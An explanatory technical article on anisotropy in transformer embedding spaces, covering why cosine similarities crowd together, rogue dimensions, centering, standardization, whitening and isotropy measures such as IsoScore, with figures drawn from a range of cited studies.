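# Anisotropy, Rogue Dimensions and Whitening in Transformer Embedding Spaces

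## Vectors, angles and variance in a transformer

Anisotropy means that a set of vectors is spread unevenly across directions. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, turn text into vectors (lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers) that often point in nearly the same direction. Researchers commonly study what a model has learned by comparing the angles between its vectors. If nearly all the angles are small, or if a few coordinates determine them, a small angle is weak evidence that two vectors have anything in common. Researchers have tried several corrections. The most thorough is whitening, a standard statistical procedure that rescales a set of vectors until every direction has the same variance.

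### From a token to a prediction

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer mixes in information from other positions in the text. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. Because of the mixing, the hidden state for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that appears throughout this literature, has 12 layers and hidden states with 768 coordinates.

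Only the final hidden state enters the prediction of the next token directly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write it λ(x), where x is the text so far; it is the context embedding of x. The model also stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The dot product λ(x)ᵀγ(y), which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, is the logit of y, a raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

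P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / [sum over all tokens y′ of exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′))]

If the logit for "king" is one unit higher than the logit for "queen" after the words "He is the", the model gives "king" about 2.7 times the probability of "queen".

Adding the same vector β to every unembedding vector γ(y) shifts every logit for a given context by the same amount, λ(x)ᵀβ. This multiplies the formula's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change, as Park and colleagues note. The mean of the unembedding vectors therefore doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it can greatly affect the angles between those vectors. In contrast, adding a constant vector to the context embedding λ(x) generally shifts different tokens' logits by different amounts, which changes the probabilities.

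The formula also describes only the last layer. Hidden states in earlier layers reach the logits through all the remaining layers, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* against applying results that rest on the softmax formula to these earlier states.

### Why researchers compare angles

A dot product grows with the lengths of the vectors as well as with their alignment. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

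cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of uᵀu. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is appealing partly because 0 seems to be a natural baseline for unrelated vectors. If vectors use all 768 dimensions evenly, two random ones typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so even 0.2 would be notable. But embeddings may not use the dimensions evenly, in which case a cosine of 0.2 may be unremarkable.

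The oldest use of the cosine is to measure word similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, checked whether pairs of words with a high cosine are also the pairs that people rate as similar. Researchers can also compare probes, which are linear classifiers that read a property off hidden states. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, which could tell "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. The weights of a probe form a vector, so a researcher can take the cosine between two probes to test whether the model encodes their properties similarly. The cosine can also be used to compare steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change the output. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss how Arditi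 and colleagues subtracted one average activation from another to get a "refusal direction". Researchers can then use the cosine to measure how close that direction is to directions for other concepts.

The claim that a model represents refusal as a direction does not itself involve angles, but, as Yao and colleagues argue, the evidence for it does, and that evidence depends on the coordinates. Rotating all vectors together or multiplying them all by the same positive number preserves their cosines, but stretching the space along one axis or moving the origin changes them. Park and colleagues raise the same problem by pointing out that measuring an angle requires choosing an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and that training does not single one out. They propose the causal inner product, which amounts to whitening with the statistics of the unembedding vectors.

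### Two meanings of anisotropy

The mean vector and the covariance matrix describe the position and shape of a cloud of vectors. The mean vector μ is the average of all the vectors. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all vectors x in the cloud. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal directions u₁, u₂, …, u_d. The cloud's variance is greatest along u₁. Among directions perpendicular to u₁, it is greatest along u₂, and so on. The variances along the principal directions, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d, make up the covariance spectrum.

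Two example clouds of points in the plane differ in mean and variance. The shifted cloud has its mean at (10, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction. It is round, but all its points lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, so the average cosine between two of them is about 0.99. The stretched cloud has its mean at the origin, with a variance of 75 horizontally and 1 vertically. Half of its points lie within seven degrees of the horizontal axis, on the left as often as on the right. The cosines between its points therefore cluster near +1 and −1 and average 0.

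People call both clouds anisotropic, but the two conditions are independent. The shifted cloud has a mean far from the origin and equal variances, while the stretched cloud has a mean near the origin and unequal variances. The "narrow cone" of vectors that people often describe is the shifted cloud. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) sketched both cases to argue that the average cosine, then the usual measure of isotropy, does not measure it at all. The average cosine falls from near 1 to near 0 when an off-centre cloud is moved to the origin, and it gives a centred cloud with variances of 75 and 1 the same perfect score as a round one. The paper reserves "isotropic" for a covariance matrix proportional to the identity, wherever the mean may be. Its mathematics is right, but a mean far from the origin does distort cosines, so the average cosine is still worth knowing, though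 not as a measure of isotropy. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports it alongside a score based on covariance alone.

The same split exists within a single coordinate. Suppose that one coordinate has the same large value c in every vector, and let a and b stand for the remaining coordinates of two vectors. A short expansion gives

cos ≈ 1 − ‖a − b‖² / (2c²)

A coordinate with a large mean and little variance pushes all cosines towards 1, but the small differences between them still depend on the other coordinates. A coordinate with mean zero and enormous variance leaves the average cosine near 0 but determines whether each pair's cosine is strongly positive or strongly negative. Timkey and van Schijndel, who named coordinates that dominate the cosine "rogue dimensions", are most concerned with the second case, because the cosine no longer reflects the rest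 of the vector.

### Four corrections

Centering subtracts the mean:

x → x − μ

Subtracting the mean μ from every vector brings the average cosine of the shifted cloud down to about 0 but has no effect on the stretched one. It also leaves the difference between any two vectors unchanged, because μ cancels. Researchers often build concept directions from such differences, and subtracting the mean doesn't change those directions.

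Standardization also divides each coordinate i by its standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardization makes the stretched cloud round only because its long side lies along an axis. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates have a variance of 38, and their covariance is 37. Standardization then divides both coordinates by the same number, which leaves the cloud as elongated as before. The method therefore suits a space distorted by a few individual coordinates.

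Removing the top D principal components works at any tilt, because it follows the cloud's own directions:

x → (x − μ) − [sum over i = 1, …, D of (uᵢᵀ(x − μ)) uᵢ]

Removing D directions also removes whatever the model encoded along them. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) objects to this loss and to having to choose D separately for each model. The removal also does not even out the remaining variances. With D = 1, the stretched two-dimensional cloud collapses onto a line, where every cosine is +1 or −1.

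Whitening keeps all the directions and rescales them:

z = W(x − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

The covariance of z is then WΣWᵀ, which equals the identity matrix. The plainest choice is W = Σ^(−1/2). It rotates the cloud onto its principal directions, divides the coordinate along each uᵢ by √sᵢ, and rotates back. The stretched cloud comes out round at any tilt. (The order of strength is a loose one, since removing components can fix a tilted cloud that standardization misses and still leave unequal coordinates that standardization would fix.)

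Whitening can amplify noise. It stretches a direction with a variance of 0.0001 a hundredfold, and if that direction held mostly noise, the noise now counts as much as anything else. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) therefore proposes a softer version, which adds a small constant ε to every sᵢ before taking the square root. Ono and colleagues treat equal variance as the condition under which cosine can work as a measure of meaning. Whitening guarantees equal variance, but experiments are needed to tell whether the new angles reflect meaning any better.

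The condition WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ does not determine W uniquely. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) explains that multiplying Σ^(−1/2) from the left by any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection) also gives a whitening matrix. The literature therefore has several named variants (PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening). ZCA whitening, which uses W = Σ^(−1/2), moves the centred vectors least in total squared distance.

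For cosines the choice makes no difference. If a and b are two whitened vectors, then (Qa)ᵀ(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = aᵀb, because QᵀQ is the identity, and the lengths stay the same by the same argument. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, give this proof and draw the consequence that any task based on cosine similarity will score the same under every variant. One can even skip W. For two differences p and q between the original vectors, the whitened cosine is

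pᵀΣ⁻¹q / √(pᵀΣ⁻¹p · qᵀΣ⁻¹q)

The rotation matters only to someone interpreting individual coordinates, as Yamagiwa and colleagues do when they look for axes with a recognisable meaning.

### "All-but-the-Top" and static word vectors

The crowding predates the transformer's dominance. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found both kinds of unevenness in static word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector whatever the context. The length of the mean vector was between about a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector (for GloVe, 3.15 against 8.30). After centering, the variance was still concentrated in roughly the first 10 of 300 principal directions. The top two visibly tracked word frequency, which has little to do with meaning.

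Their remedy was to centre the vectors and then remove the top components, about one for every hundred dimensions. They used three for word2vec and two for GloVe. This went against custom, since people who reduce dimensions to get rid of noise normally throw away the weakest directions and keep the strongest. (The algorithm as printed projects the uncentred vector, which would leave a constant offset along the removed directions. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), which applied the method to vectors from transformers, repeats that line. The formula given earlier uses the centred vector.)

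To measure isotropy, Mu and Viswanath summed exp(cᵀv(w)) over all word vectors v(w) for various unit vectors c, then divided the smallest sum by the largest. A ratio of 1 means the sum is the same in every direction. The ratio rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. In their expansion of the exponential, the first-order term doesn't depend on direction if the mean is zero, and the second-order term doesn't if the spectrum is flat, so the ratio reflects both meanings of anisotropy.

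The practical gains were uneven. Across seven sets of human similarity ratings, the correlation with people's judgments (on a scale to 100) rose by an average of 1.7 points for word2vec and GloVe vectors combined. GloVe's correlation fell from 76.96 to 74.36 on RG65, the oldest of the seven sets, although Mu and Viswanath describe the improvement as consistent. On sentence similarity, where each sentence was represented by the average of its word vectors, GloVe improved far more (49.19 to 56.76) than word2vec (60.88 to 61.45).

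Total accuracy on word analogies rose only slightly, from 72.93% to 73.44% for word2vec and from 76.89% to 77.15% for GloVe. To complete "a is to b as c is to …", the standard method looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with v(b) − v(a) + v(c). Mu and Viswanath suspect that the subtraction already cancelled much of what their procedure removes. This can explain only part of the result, because one copy of the mean remains in v(c).

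The centering step is still used. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), whose anisotropy comparison covers six large recent language models, subtracts the mean before computing any cosine and credits Mu and Viswanath for the practice.

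## Measurements of how tightly the vectors crowd together

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, made the narrow cone a standard picture. Ethayarajh ran sentences from a set of similarity tasks through GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that reads the words on both sides of each position) and ELMo (an older recurrent network), then averaged the cosines between 1,000 randomly sampled words in different contexts at each layer. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also had generally higher averages in their upper layers, though BERT's second-to-last layer was well above its last. Only ELMo's input layer, whose vectors do not depend on context, showed no crowding. ELMo has no attention layers, so the crowding is not unique to transformers.

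These averages are the baseline for interpreting any other cosine. If two uses of the word "dog" have a cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than a typical random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from every similarity measured in that layer. After this adjustment, words from the same sentence in GPT-2 were no more alike than words picked at random.

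*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to newer models. The average cosine between unrelated questions exceeded 0.90 in several models of the Qwen family. With b for this baseline, the normalised similarity is

(cos − b) / (1 − b)

The formula gives unrelated pairs a score of 0 and identical vectors a score of 1. This makes models and layers easier to compare but doesn't change how pairs rank within a layer. If a few coordinates determine which pairs rank highest before the formula is applied, they still do afterwards.

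### Average cosines in newer studies

Ono and colleagues compared older and newer kinds of embedding, using 2,000 vectors per model. The mean cosine was 0.059 for word2vec, 0.192 for GloVe and, at the last layer of each transformer, 0.821 for BERT, 0.954 for RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and 0.997 for GPT-2. GPT-2's cosines had a standard deviation of only 0.003, so a pair with a cosine of 0.99 would be unusually dissimilar.

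High averages are common in recent models too. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, sampled 5,000 random pairs of hidden states per layer, using sentences in ten languages. Averages for the six models they present as representative ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosine similarities of only about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, against about 0.8 for a Pythia model, with little change from layer to layer. It compared the last hidden states of different prompts. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that found cosine similarity rising through the layers of Llama, but between vectors from the same prompt, which shared much of their context.

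Crowding also depends on the language of the text. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* compared 30 languages in nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between a language's average cosine and the amount of web text available in it was −0.95, so languages with less text tended to have more crowded vectors. An average cosine therefore depends on the model, layer, text sample and way of forming pairs, and two published figures are comparable only if all of these match.

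### Measures based on variance

Two other common measures use only the covariance spectrum s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_d, so centering doesn't affect them as it does the average cosine. The simpler one is the share of variance in the top directions. Some researchers report s₁ divided by the sum of all the variances, and others count the directions needed to reach a fixed share, such as 98%.

The other is IsoScore, from Rudman and colleagues. They compute it by rescaling the spectrum, measuring its distance from a perfectly flat one and converting that distance to a scale from 0 to 1. The algebra simplifies to

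k = (s₁ + … + s_d)² / (s₁² + … + s_d²)

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1)

If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, k equals m. So k is an effective number of directions in use, and IsoScore is roughly k divided by the number of available dimensions.

The two example clouds from the previous section get opposite verdicts from the average cosine and IsoScore:

| Cloud | Average cosine | Variance in top direction | IsoScore |
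|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted: mean (10, 0), variances 1 and 1 | 0.99 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Stretched: mean (0, 0), variances 75 and 1 | 0 | 99% | 0.03 |

Even two variance-based measures can disagree. Take a cloud in 100 dimensions with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 99. It takes 97 directions to reach 98% of the variance, which suggests an almost round cloud, but k is about 3.9 and IsoScore is 0.03. The number of directions depends on the many small variances, while IsoScore depends mostly on the one large variance.

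Holmström and colleagues found the disagreement between mean and variance in real models. The last column counts the principal directions needed to hold 98% of the variance, at the layer where one of their measures of sharing between languages peaks:

| Model | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
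| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, and both have 4,096-dimensional hidden states. But OPT's variance is spread over most of the space, while almost all of Qwen's lies in a plane. OPT looks more like the shifted cloud, and Qwen seems to combine a mean far from the origin with an extremely uneven spectrum. Centering would remove much of the anisotropy in OPT but leave a large part of it in Qwen.

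Qwen3-8B encodes more than two properties. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a text's language and found this information largely outside the top directions. A direction can hold a tiny share of the variance and still carry a property that a probe can easily detect.

Training can also change the average cosine without changing IsoScore. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* further trained Qwen3 8B on African languages with a penalty on high cosines. The model's average cosine in the final layer fell by 0.69, but its IsoScore stayed the same to three decimal places.

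### Sample size and the limits of IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues applied IsoScore to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), and every model scored below 0.18. In a space of 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to effectively using about 139 dimensions. GPT and GPT-2 scored far lower. Rudman and colleagues write that these two do not use even one dimension fully. That cannot be literally true, since k is never below 1, but both models are close to the minimum.

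The same study used 250,000 pairs and found much lower average cosines than earlier work had. It attributes the difference to sampling noise in studies that used as few as 1,000 pairs. That is hard to accept, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Their standard deviation is therefore at most 1, and the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Differences in the text or in the choice of tokens seem more likely explanations.

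Small samples are a bigger problem for the covariance spectrum. With 5,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, even a perfectly round Gaussian cloud would get an IsoScore of only about 0.55, because chance alone makes the estimated variances unequal. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* used 5,000 vectors per layer, and two of its models have 4,096 dimensions. This affects the absolute scores more than comparisons between languages at the same sample size.

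IsoScore also barely distinguishes between very uneven clouds. In 768 dimensions, a cloud with half its variance in one direction scores about 0.004 and one with 90% there scores about 0.0003, if the remaining variance is spread evenly, so both look like zero on a chart from 0 to 1.

### From the first layer to the last

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) centered the vectors from every layer of a range of models and measured the share of variance in the top direction. They used Wikipedia text in batches of at least 4,096 vectors. The decoders, which predict the next token from the preceding ones, included GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon. The encoders, which see the text on both sides of a token, were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The share followed a bell-shaped curve across the decoders' layers, highest in the middle, but stayed fairly level across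 the encoders' layers.

This is compatible with Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's vectors crowd together most in the last layer, because Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the mean and Ethayarajh did not. In a model's later layers, the variance can spread out again across more directions while the mean moves further from the origin relative to that spread. The average cosine then rises even though the top direction's share of the variance falls.

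Llama models show a similar contrast. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that their average cosine similarity jumps in the second layer, falls back, stays fairly stable through the middle layers and generally rises again towards the end, which is nearly the reverse of a bell curve.

Rudman and colleagues report a third profile, in which IsoScore does not fall significantly between early and late layers. This is weak evidence against the bell curve, because if GPT-2's scores are near zero in every layer, a large change in the top direction's share of variance could barely affect them. For decoders, "the middle layers are the most anisotropic" is therefore a sound summary only if anisotropy means concentration of variance in one direction.

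### The large Pythia models

Most of these studies found some form of crowding, and many researchers came to regard it as a general property of transformers. However, Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the large models in the Pythia family, a set of open models released with checkpoints from throughout their training, are isotropic. They define isotropy as a uniform distribution around the origin, which rules out both a mean far from the origin and unequal variances. They trace the models' isotropy to the final layer normalisation, which rescales each vector just before the model computes its logits.

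*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports an average cosine of 0.8 for a Pythia model. This may be compatible with the finding of isotropy, because the figure leaves out the last layer. If the final normalisation produces the isotropy, hidden states could be crowded before it and evenly spread after it. The two results may also concern models of different sizes. Either way, a researcher who compares vectors from the middle of a Pythia model shouldn't assume that they are isotropic.

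One family of exceptions refutes the claim that every transformer must end up with crowded context embeddings, but we can't tell from it how common such exceptions are.

### Small and large models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, compared models of different sizes within the same family. They fed each model 100 random sequences of Wikipedia text, computed the cosine between every pair of tokens within a sequence, and tracked how the distribution changed across layers. They call the concentration of cosines near 1 "embedding condensation". In the smallest GPT-2, nearly all the cosines ended up close to 1. In Qwen3-0.6B, the cosines also moved toward 1, but less far. In the largest GPT-2 and in Qwen3-32B, the cosines either stayed moderate or rose at first and then gradually fell. Other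 Qwen generations and the BLOOM family showed the same trend, as did GPT-2 models on medical, film-review and question-answering texts.

Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, and random vectors are closer to perpendicular when they have more dimensions. To separate the effect of model size from such confounders, Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-like models on a billion tokens each, varying only the width of the feed-forward layers and keeping the dimension of the hidden states the same. The hidden states of the larger models still condensed less, so dimension cannot be the whole explanation.

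Liu and colleagues' main statistic is the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine, which measures how consistently the cosine rises but not how high it is. A model whose average rises with every layer, but only from 0.10 to 0.12, would score a perfect 1, while a model that stays around 0.95 could score 0. They also report the average cosine over the last few layers, where the advantage of larger models is less pronounced.

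The figures from Holmström and colleagues show the opposite trend for BLOOM, rising from 0.86 for the 560-million-parameter model to 0.95 for the one with 7.1 billion. Those pairs were random hidden states rather than tokens from one sequence, so both findings can be right. The finding that larger models show less condensation concerns how tokens within a text draw together with depth. Raw cosines in a large model still can't be assumed reliable, since Qwen3-8B's average is 0.99.

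### Unembedding vectors

Unembedding vectors form a separate cloud from the hidden states, and this cloud supplies the statistics for the causal inner product. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report its condition number for 18 models. The condition number is the largest variance along any principal direction divided by the smallest. A selection shows the range:

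| Model | Vocabulary | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 152,000 | 2,600 |
| JetMoE-8B | 32,000 | 3,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 152,000 | 16,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128,000 | 25,000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 256,000 | 160,000 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 284,000 |

Whitening divides each direction by the square root of its variance, so it would stretch the weakest direction in Mistral-7B about 530 times as much as the strongest. The factor is about 50 in Qwen3-0.6B. Acharya and colleagues attribute the differences primarily to vocabulary size, but their numbers don't support this well, because Mistral-7B and JetMoE-8B have vocabularies of the same size and condition numbers that differ by a factor of 77.

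A condition number uses only the largest and smallest values in the spectrum, so it can make the variance look more uneven than it is. In eight of the models, the strongest tenth of the directions held between 26% and 40% of the variance, and the weakest tenth held 1.5% to 2.6%. Each would hold 10% if the spectrum were flat. The variance was far more concentrated in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, where two directions held 98% of it.

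These "variances" also include the mean. Acharya and colleagues did not centre the vectors, and they list this among their limitations. They averaged γγᵀ over the tokens of one language and added a small constant λ for numerical stability, which gives

Σ + μμᵀ + λI

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the unembedding vectors, and I is the identity matrix. A cloud with variance 1 in every direction, centred 100 units from the origin, would have a condition number of about 10,000 by this method. Since the mean doesn't affect predictions, two models with identical behaviour could have very different condition numbers.

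The same shares also limit the mean offset. The squared length of μ is at most the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which is at most the total for the strongest tenth of the directions. So in the eight models, the squared length of the mean is at most about 40% of the average squared length of an unembedding vector. If the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine between two random ones is at most about 0.4. Unembedding vectors in these models may have a substantial offset, but they cannot form the kind of cone that GPT-2's last hidden states do.

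### Cause and harm

Ethayarajh found that almost all the layers that mix in context were more crowded than the input layer, and suggested that crowding is inherent to contextualisation or at least a by-product of it. The finding fits that idea, but later layers differ from the input in many other ways, and the large Pythia models use context too. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) states that it correlates factors with anisotropy and does not identify causes, which is a weaker claim than its title makes. Liu and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by training four models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward layers. Wider layers reduced condensation under those conditions, but the experiment does not show by what mechanism.

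The evidence that crowding harms performance is just as indirect. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that large models perform better because they resist condensation, but extra parameters could independently improve performance and reduce condensation. Models also perform worse and have more crowded vectors in languages with little training text, but the shortage of text could cause both. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that concentration in a few directions may instead help large models generalise by acting as an implicit dimension reduction.

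A model can make good predictions even when its context embeddings have a high average cosine, as long as the small differences between them change the dot products in the softmax, and so the logits, enough. The immediate problem is that a researcher may misread a cosine of 0.95 as a sign of similarity.

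## Breaking the cosine down by coordinate

A high average cosine can come from small offsets in hundreds of coordinates or from a huge offset in one. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one term per coordinate to find out which was true of four transformers. In the later layers, one to three rogue dimensions usually accounted for most of the average.

### Contributions to the average cosine

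The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine is one too:

cos(u, v) = [sum over i = 1, …, d of uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)]

Term i is the contribution of coordinate i to the cosine. Averaged over many random pairs, the contributions add up to the average cosine. A coordinate's share is its average contribution divided by the average cosine.

The two tokens in a random pair are drawn independently, so coordinate i's average contribution to the cosine is the square of its mean across unit-length vectors. Coordinates with means far from zero therefore contribute the most, while those with a mean of zero contribute nothing on average, however much they vary.

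Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test. They deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosine of every pair and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The square of that correlation, r², is the proportion of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates account for. The deleted coordinates hardly affected which pairs came out as similar if r² is near 1, and almost entirely determined it if r² is near 0.

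The models were GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a transformer that learns to predict words in shuffled orders), all with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They processed 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia in sequences of 128, and the data were 500,000 random pairs from those tokens.

| Vectors | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of next two | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
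| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 53.4% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 20.9% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.5% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 28.2% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 4.6% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
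| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 19.1% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

A single coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average cosine in layer 11 of XLNet. Deleting one coordinate from BERT's layer 11 or XLNet's layer 12 left cosines that were almost uncorrelated with the originals. The static vectors had no such dominant coordinates.

With five coordinates removed, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Removing them also reversed one of Ethayarajh's more surprising results, that in the full space, two uses of the same word in late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet were no more similar than two random words. Without the five coordinates, two uses of the same word were clearly more similar than two random words in all layers, so the models had kept information about the word's identity that the full-space cosine didn't show.

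The published tables seem to contain copying errors. In every layer of all four transformers, the r² values for deleting five coordinates are the same, to three decimals, as those for deleting three. The values for RoBERTa and XLNet are also identical in the cosine test and a parallel test with Euclidean distance. XLNet's 0.028 could therefore come from either test, though Timkey and van Schijndel draw the same conclusion from both.

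### A worked example

In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180. The other coordinates average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose that coordinate 667 were exactly 180 in every vector and that the other 767 were independent noise around zero. The squares of the noise would add up to about 767 × 0.77² ≈ 455 per vector, and its products would cancel on average. This gives

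expected cosine ≈ 180² / (180² + 455) ≈ 0.986

The result is higher than the average of 0.884 measured in layer 12, the layer the mean of 180 comes from, and close to the 0.981 measured in layer 11. The most likely reason it is too high for layer 12 is that the calculation ignores the variance of coordinate 667.

If one token in 15 had a value near 0 in coordinate 667 and all the others had a value near 193, the mean would still be 180. The coordinate would then contribute about 0.86 to the average cosine, which is what Timkey and van Schijndel measured (97.3% of 0.884). Other distributions would also fit, but this one makes it easy to work out what centering does.

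### Constant and variable coordinates

The earlier approximation for a coordinate with the same value c in every vector has an exact form when the rest of each vector has the same length r. If θ is the angle between the remaining parts of two vectors, their full cosine is

(c² + r² cos θ) / (c² + r²)

This expression increases with cos θ, so every pair keeps its rank. With c = 180 and r² = 455, the range from −1 to 1 shrinks to 0.972 to 1, but this doesn't affect results that depend only on the ranking.

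Even a constant coordinate changes the ranking somewhat if the remaining parts differ in length, because the full cosine then depends on the distance between those parts as well as their angle. Timkey and van Schijndel describe a constant coordinate as adding a constant to the cosine, which overlooks its effect on the vectors' lengths. With a constant coordinate and Gaussian noise in the others, r² would be only about 0.5, so RoBERTa's 0.566 is weak evidence that its top coordinate varies much. The values near 0.03 and 0.05 for XLNet and BERT are much harder to explain with a constant coordinate.

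A coordinate that varies widely keeps its influence after centering. In the simple XLNet distribution, subtracting the mean puts most tokens at 13 in coordinate 667 and the rare ones at −180. The expected cosine is then about 0.27 between two ordinary tokens, 0.99 between two rare tokens, and −0.52 between one of each. The ranking of pairs still depends heavily on which group each token belongs to.

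Timkey and van Schijndel observed this failure in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance. Centering lowered the average cosine, but one to three coordinates still drove the differences between pairs. Standardization also scales each coordinate to unit variance. In the example, coordinate 667 has a standard deviation of about 48, so dividing by it moves the two groups to 0.27 and −3.7. The rest of the standardized vector has a length of about 28.

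### First positions and full stops

The rogue dimensions vary with properties that have little to do with meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted each model's highest-variance coordinate over 10,000 tokens, and the values often formed separate clusters for full stops or for the first token of the input (position 0).

In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between tokens at position 0 was above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. For tokens at other positions, the averages were 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. A researcher who compares the first words of two sentences may therefore be measuring only their shared position. Dropping position 0 doesn't remove all the anisotropy, because the average cosine between the other tokens is still high.

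A few very long vectors at such positions may also explain why removing the top three coordinates in GPT-2's layer 9 affected Euclidean distances much more than cosines. The cosines computed without those coordinates still accounted for 49% of the variation in the original cosines, while the equivalent figure for Euclidean distances was 0.2%. Cosine ignores vector length, but an extremely long vector is far from every ordinary one in Euclidean distance.

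### Effects on the model's predictions

A cosine that depends on a few coordinates would still reflect the model's behaviour if those coordinates also determined what the model predicts. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether they do by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured the change over 10,000 predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

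In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the rogue dimensions that dominated the cosine accounted for only a tiny share of the total effect on predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. Deleting a rogue dimension still often changed the predictions more than deleting an ordinary coordinate did.

The softmax formula shows how this can happen in a last layer. Setting coordinate i of the context embedding to zero lowers the logit of token y by λᵢ(x)γᵢ(y). If γᵢ(y) is nearly the same for all tokens, all the logits shift together and the probabilities barely change, however large λᵢ(x) is.

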